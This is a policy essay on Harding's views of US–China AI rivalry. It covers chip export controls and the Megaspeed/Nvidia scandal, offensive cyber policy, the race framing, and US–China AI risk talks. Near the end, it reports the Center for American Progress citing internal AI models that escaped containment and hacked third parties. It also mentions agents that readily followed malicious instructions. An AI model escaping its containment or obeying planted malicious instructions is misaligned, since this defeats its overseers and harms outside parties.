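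The spying claim is also an allegation. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) says Megaspeed's controlling shareholder is reportedly alleged to be a spy for Beijing. On 8 November Nvidia opened an investigation into its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his links with a Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of spying. Huang had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, while lobbying to sell more chips to China.

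After Singapore detained the executive, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was happening. The Justice Department later took over the case. Grunewald gives this order of events, but it does not show that the lawyer's inquiry caused the change.

Huang resigned in November. Later that month the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts the American technology a company can receive. Shilov (2026) noted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that weaker chips might still get through. Huang faced a Senate hearing on 3 December and was back in charge of Nvidia by the next day, according to Nanos and colleagues, who expect more legislation.

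### What Harding told Bloomberg

Harding's interview came two days after the first reports of the blacklisting. She said policymakers should examine exports of advanced chips more closely because companies in China had obtained leading technology and were now using and copying it. She added that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that selling chips to China would hold back its domestic industry. EconoTimes paraphrases her throughout, so her own wording may have been more precise.

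In that account, she did not name a chip that China had copied. Having a chip to study is different from being able to manufacture it, which is why the controls also cover the factory tools. Copying explains at most part of China's progress in AI models. According to a commentary on DeepSeek in The Cipher Brief, Chinese developers were "more than capable of innovating, not just imitating". Allen agreed, though he also thought there was strong evidence that DeepSeek had trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

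Bloomberg asked Harding about a Wall Street Journal report on an intelligence assessment of a relationship linked to Nvidia and Megaspeed. She said the conclusion could be correct, but she wanted to see the evidence. She would ask the agencies what supported their view, whether it had changed, and whether they had tested other explanations. These questions reflect her background as an analyst and congressional overseer, and they are good ones to ask when the public has only a leaked conclusion. She questioned the claim about copying less rigorously.

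She was confident about China's intentions. She said that Beijing had made access to advanced chips a priority in its five-year plans, that its officials linked leadership in AI to national security and economic power, and that it had ample resources to pursue the technology through different channels. This last point fits the evidence on smuggling and renting well.

Harding said that with careful policy the United States could keep trading with China and still control access to American technology. She said the economic relationship mattered to both countries and to the rest of the world. She explained that different parts of government argue for their own priorities and the president chooses among them. She also said trade policy was not her area of expertise.

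"Closer scrutiny" could mean a complete ban on chip sales, but it could also mean stricter checks on the buyers of chips that Washington already allows. Citing her as a supporter of a complete ban would therefore be wrong.

### The case for selling chips

Washington has alternated between restricting and allowing chip sales to China. The Trump administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for China, in April 2025, then announced in December that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200. A January 2026 rule lets officials approve licences case by case, and IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that it could permit exports of up to one million chips. In a piece published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith notes that the administration still opposed sending China the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell line, but complains that its policy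 has become less clear.

Supporters of sales argue that Chinese developers who can buy from Nvidia will keep using its products, which deprives Huawei of customers and money. Harding says this argument left some policymakers feeling misled. Its weak point is the assumption that Chinese demand decides how fast Huawei grows. Gerard DiPippo of the RAND Corporation, quoted by Allen, expects China's central and local governments to keep supporting high-tech industries even if the economy is weak. If so, Huawei can lose sales to Nvidia and still get the money to catch up.

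In the interview, Harding did not address a better argument for sales. If about a million restricted chips have already reached China, some licensed sales might replace illegal ones that Washington cannot see. While the A800 and H800 were legal, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling because those chips were good enough. Smuggling grew after Washington banned them. Unlike smuggling, licensed sales come with a named buyer and conditions that officials can enforce, and under the current policy the US government also takes a share of the revenue. Stratechery, the newsletter of the technology analyst Ben Thompson, called the H200 decision a good one.

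But legal sales can also add to China's total computing power. CNAS's *Selling H200s to China Erodes Main U.S. Advantage* (2026) cites a report that China could buy twice as much AI computing power as it can produce at home. If it did, and kept up its own production, it would have three times as much as from domestic chips alone. Janet Egan, also of CNAS, said that preventing military use of the chips would be "virtually impossible", so knowing who bought them would not show how they were used. Sales to China may also leave fewer chips for American companies. Allen made that argument when Nvidia could not meet demand, but how well it applies to the H200 depends on which parts of the supply chain have shortages.

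In the 2022 episode, legal chips stopped the smuggling because they were nearly as good as the banned ones, which is also why the controls did so little to slow Chinese AI. A chip weak enough to preserve the American lead may be too weak to stop smuggling. The evidence on this point supports Harding's caution, but it doesn't show where to set the limit.

### Advice for companies that spies target

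Harding says more about protecting the companies that make the technology. A month before the interview, she published *No Front Lines*, a CSIS guide written with Julia Dickson and Aosheng Pusztaszeri. It is for companies that never considered themselves defence businesses but are now caught up in conflict. The guide covers how they can make decisions and reduce their risks when information is poor, and how the US government can assess and reduce the threats to them.

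She made the same case on Bloomberg, citing companies in the Gulf and Ukraine as well as Nvidia. She said chief executives need strong relationships with the US government and contacts at the FBI they can call with problems or questions. Her colleague A'ndre Gonawela added in *The Nvidia Controversy Should Put Corporations on High Alert* (2026) that companies at the centre of the US–China rivalry should protect their executives and plan for one of them leaving suddenly.

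Calling the FBI helps only if the government gives something useful back. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that some executives say the government's help against foreign spies is often one-sided. In *National Security*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also urged the FBI in October to strengthen its partnerships against people who collect sensitive information for foreign states.

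Nvidia fits the other half of Harding's advice poorly. Its chief executive already lobbied the government on chip sales, and its top lawyer could reach the officials investigating one of its biggest customers in Southeast Asia. Those relationships did not prevent the scandal, and the lawyer's call became part of it. A company in that position needs an FBI contact it can warn about a suspicious customer, even when the warning might cost it billions in sales.

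## Racing or caution: Harding beside other national-security voices

Harding wants the US government to accept more risk when it hacks its adversaries, just as she wants it to accept more when it buys AI tools. In January 2026 she told a House homeland security subcommittee that the default answer to a proposed offensive cyber operation should be "yes". Anyone who objected would have to prove that the operation was too risky, instead of the operators having to prove it was safe.

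Harding thinks restraint has failed to deter attacks. In late 2023, Iran's Revolutionary Guard attacked American water plants. Around the same time, the NSA and outside researchers renewed their warnings about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into water, power and port systems on the US mainland and in Guam. That access could let Beijing disrupt life around the bases from which American troops would deploy in a Pacific war. Harding wants Washington to announce that it will treat a cyberattack that endangers lives like any other attack on civilians. It would respond to an adversary's whole pattern of attacks, with economic or military measures if it chose.

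### A default of "yes"

In her 2024 statement on AI tools, Harding similarly shifted the burden of proof from the companies to the security officers. But a mistake in a cyber operation could do much more harm. An agency can usually remove a bad AI tool it has tried on an unclassified system, while a hacker may be unable to undo an intrusion, and the victim may retaliate against people who had no part in the decision.

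Harding does set some limits. The United States would refuse to target civilian critical infrastructure, and the NSA, the CIA and Cyber Command would get more freedom only for low- and moderate-risk missions. She also wants Washington to assume that any cyberattack on American critical infrastructure is meant to destroy. But American operators would spend months preparing access to foreign networks, including some that soldiers and civilians share. If Beijing made the same assumption, it could mistake preparations in a shared network for the start of an attack. Her testimony does not address this risk.

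Harding's written testimony never mentions AI. According to Nextgov's *Experts press for large‑scale US offensive cyber operations at House hearing*, another witness, Joe Lin, asked Congress to support hacking software that works "under human authorization at machine speed". Lin runs Twenty, a company that specialises in offensive cyber operations.

The two statements suggest that Harding thinks governments underestimate the harm of doing nothing. They don't support the conclusion that she wants AI to run cyber operations, or that she thinks a company's request to release a powerful model should be approved by default. In both, she was discussing how agencies use tools, not how fast companies should build more capable ones.

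Harding does not appear to have taken a public position on safety rules for AI developers, a pause in development, AI talks with China, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it. CSIS lists her ten latest items up to January 2026, and none has a title on these subjects. She may have discussed them elsewhere, for instance when she interviewed the journalist Mishal Husain about AI and global leadership for CSIS's *The Global Leadership Reset* (2026). The AI dangers she does write about are poisoned data, invented findings and foreign penetration, which all matter to an agency using somebody else's model.

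### Is there one race?

In 2023 Harding and Ghoorhoo wrote that a technology race underlies most of the contest with China. Two specialists rejected the idea of a single AI race in a June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, said that American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do any mental task a human can. China's leaders take AI just as seriously, he said, but mostly want to put it into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. R. David Edelman, the Obama administration's chief cyber diplomat, said the American labs were "chasing the prize" while China was pursuing practical uses of AI.

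China's different direction in AI may not be entirely a choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes it to constraints on Chinese industry as well as to Beijing's policy. A developer without enough chips to train the largest models has good reason to concentrate on cheap, useful ones, and might change its goals if it got more chips.

Xi Jinping has called technology "the main arena of international competition", and China's latest five-year plan puts AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing. Edelman thinks the idea of a race is more deeply rooted in Chinese policy than in American policy, where officials often use it to justify what they already wanted to do. Chan criticises the race metaphor but still wants the United States to keep its lead in a few narrow areas, above all cyber. He said it would be bad for the United States if China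 were first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, and tested it on American defences.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, objects to judging the AI race by who invents first. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that a country's long-run growth depends more on its ability to spread a technology through its economy than on inventing it first. The Soviet Union looked strong to analysts who counted its inventions, but it was poor at spreading them.

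He tested the idea on China by sorting the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that measure invention and those that measure spread. China's average world rank was about 14 on invention, close to the American average of 12, but 47 on spread, compared with 27 for the United States. He concluded that most assessments overrate China.

Those figures are older than ChatGPT, and China has pushed adoption hard since then. Tencent's chatbot passed 50 million daily users during the 2026 Lunar New Year holiday, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security. But Ding had already credited China with spreading consumer products such as mobile payments quickly. His doubts were about factories, cloud computing and small businesses. Chan expects China to do well in factories because it has the largest manufacturing industry and the strongest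 supply chain for robot parts. Those are good reasons to expect fast adoption, but he and Edelman gave no figures showing that it has happened.

Harding's later work fits Ding's view better than the idea of a sprint to AGI, since by 2025 she was stressing how fast a military can absorb new tools. Ding says his argument applies mainly to economic competition and that invention may deserve more weight in military power. But he adds that a military can be first to field an advanced system and still fail to spread it through its units. Harding makes a similar complaint about the intelligence agencies.

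Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence for policy, asks what winning would mean. In 2023, Harding answered that it would mean influence, deterrence and a better position in a war. These are all matters of degree, so the race she describes has no end point.

### How far behind is China?

In 2023 Ding and two co-authors wrote that China trailed in language models by "years, not months", which is no longer true. Edelman said in June 2026 that the American lead was three, six or 18 months, depending on whom you ask. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a clip played on the same podcast, said China was "trailing substantially". A month later Representative Michael McCaul put the gap at three to five months during the CSIS wargame, though the House Homeland Security Committee quotes him as saying China is "no longer months behind us".

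None of them explained how they measured the gap. A comparison in Remler's study supports the lower estimates. In February 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5, which scored just behind GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on popular coding tests. Both American models were less than three months old. But coding tests measure only part of what a model can do, and the comparison leaves out models that American companies have not yet released.

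The gap in compute will probably last longer. Chan cited estimates that American spending on data centres and computing will reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. He doubts that Huawei's chips will ever match Nvidia's one for one, though Huawei can link more of them together. China has more spare electricity and is adding capacity faster. Its total compute is hard to estimate because, according to Grunewald, almost half of it may come from smuggled or remotely accessed chips.

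Remler thinks policymakers pay too much attention to the gap between American and Chinese systems. He argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign by itself endangers Americans whether or not an American system is better. Policy that follows the rankings makes officials complacent when the lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. He wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. By June the department had published only three, all of them weeks or months late.

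Remler's approach usefully corrects Harding's emphasis on advantage, although the two can work together. Jensen and Harding ask for lists of signs that rivals are adopting AI, which would provide some of the information Remler wants. Relative strength still matters for defence, because a defender with a better model may find and fix a flaw before an attacker can use it.

### Is slow adoption or hasty adoption the greater danger?

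Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, shares Harding's fear of moving too slowly. Her *Foreign Affairs* article "Spy vs. AI" compares AI with the U-2 spy plane. In the early 1950s the United States had outdated German photographs of the Soviet Union and no way to see inside its closed airspace, but within a few years the U-2 was bringing back pictures. Neuberger wants the United States to be the first to benefit from AI, protect itself against hostile uses and use the technology within democratic law.

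The U-2 is also an example of the harm a bold intelligence programme can do. The Soviet Union shot one down in May 1960, about two weeks before a summit in Paris, and the summit collapsed.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit whose leaders include former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also wants faster adoption. In *Intelligence Innovation*, Usher, Kurata and colleagues (2024) urge intelligence agencies to use generative AI at every stage of their work, from collecting information to judging the quality of finished reports. They warn that agencies that fail to change risk being surprised and becoming much less relevant.

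Harding has good reason to take her case to Congress, because US intelligence agencies have usually changed after an intelligence failure, a foreign policy crisis, pressure from Congress or the arrival of new leaders. New technology led to new agencies, such as the one that runs spy satellites, but never transformed the whole system.

Edelman worries more about speed. He described a possible crisis over a downed plane or a malfunctioning air-defence system that had some AI in it. Nobody would be able to explain what had happened, and each side would suspect the other of fielding the technology too early. Officials would have less time to talk and might trust the machine because it seemed smarter than they were. He contrasted these officials with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

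Edelman also cautioned against overstating this. Fifteen years ago, people predicted that cyberwar would force leaders to decide everything at network speed, but it mostly has not. The United States still responds when and how it chooses, often without cyber weapons.

The two fears are about different tools. Harding's case for starting sooner is strong for an AI assistant that summarises foreign newspapers, because it can make mistakes for months while analysts learn how far to trust it. A missile-warning system may get only one serious test, and trying it first on unclassified systems would not show how it behaves in a crisis.

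### Does an American lead make safety easier?

A country that is well ahead has time to test its models, while one that fears losing may skip the tests. Ding drew a similar conclusion in 2023, when he told senators that American regulation would not let China race ahead. Remler gives a reason to care who leads, citing a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. He also argues that Beijing uses the word "safety" to include political control, since its 2025 safety framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among the risks.

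Ding's argument is harder to make now. A rule that delayed American models by six months would have mattered little when Chinese developers were years behind, but it could erase a lead of three to five months. The actual loss might be smaller, because Chinese developers learn partly by training on the outputs of better American models and would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. Nobody knows how large that effect would be.

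A bigger lead could also make the rivalry more dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one country seemed close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project by hacking it or even attacking the data centres. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter countries from trying, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack.

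Schmidt's two positions are compatible, since an agency can adopt AI quickly without its government trying to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's idea that the threat of sabotage creates stability fits less easily with Harding's cyber policy. She wants Washington to presume that any cyberattack on critical infrastructure is intended to be destructive, and to threaten a severe response. If Washington counted large AI data centres as critical infrastructure, sabotage meant to prevent a race for dominance could start a war.

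A lead also does little to help a country that cannot control its own models. The Center for American Progress points to recent cases in which companies' internal models escaped containment and hacked third parties. It wants Washington and Beijing to create time for safety work to catch up. Harding's silence matters most on this issue, because her arguments for moving faster assume that the danger comes from an adversary or a faulty tool.

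### Can the rivals agree on limits?

In 2024 presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that even this agreement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because China is suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so Beijing also had to differ openly with Moscow.

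The first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls.

Washington tried to avoid that problem in 2026. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. According to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), the two governments agreed later that month to set up a communication channel and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November.

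In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that President Trump had directed the dialogue on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) says the dialogue will also cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them. It is unclear whether the November round took place.

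The channel is close to what Chan recommended before the presidents met in Beijing in May. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* quotes his call for official channels, nonbinding safety guidelines and limited sharing of information about incidents. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three American policy specialists who visited China that spring, argue that the two countries share an interest in preventing loss of control over AI. That is a promising subject for rivals to discuss, because neither government gains if its own AI stops obeying it.

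Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further and propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI advances. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and ban some research, but people would keep access to today's safe applications. Verification is central to the proposal because the two sides do not trust each other. The trade in hidden chips would make verification hard, since inspectors could not limit training on computers they did not know about. An alert channel would require far less, but each government would still have to be willing to report its own embarrassing failures.

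Harding's testimony offers one argument for trying. She supports international norms for cyber operations even though she expects many states to ignore them, because a clear rule reduces uncertainty about what will happen when a state breaks it. She has not applied this argument to AI, and it holds only if the rule is clear. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without an agreed threshold, either government could decide that its incident was too small to report.
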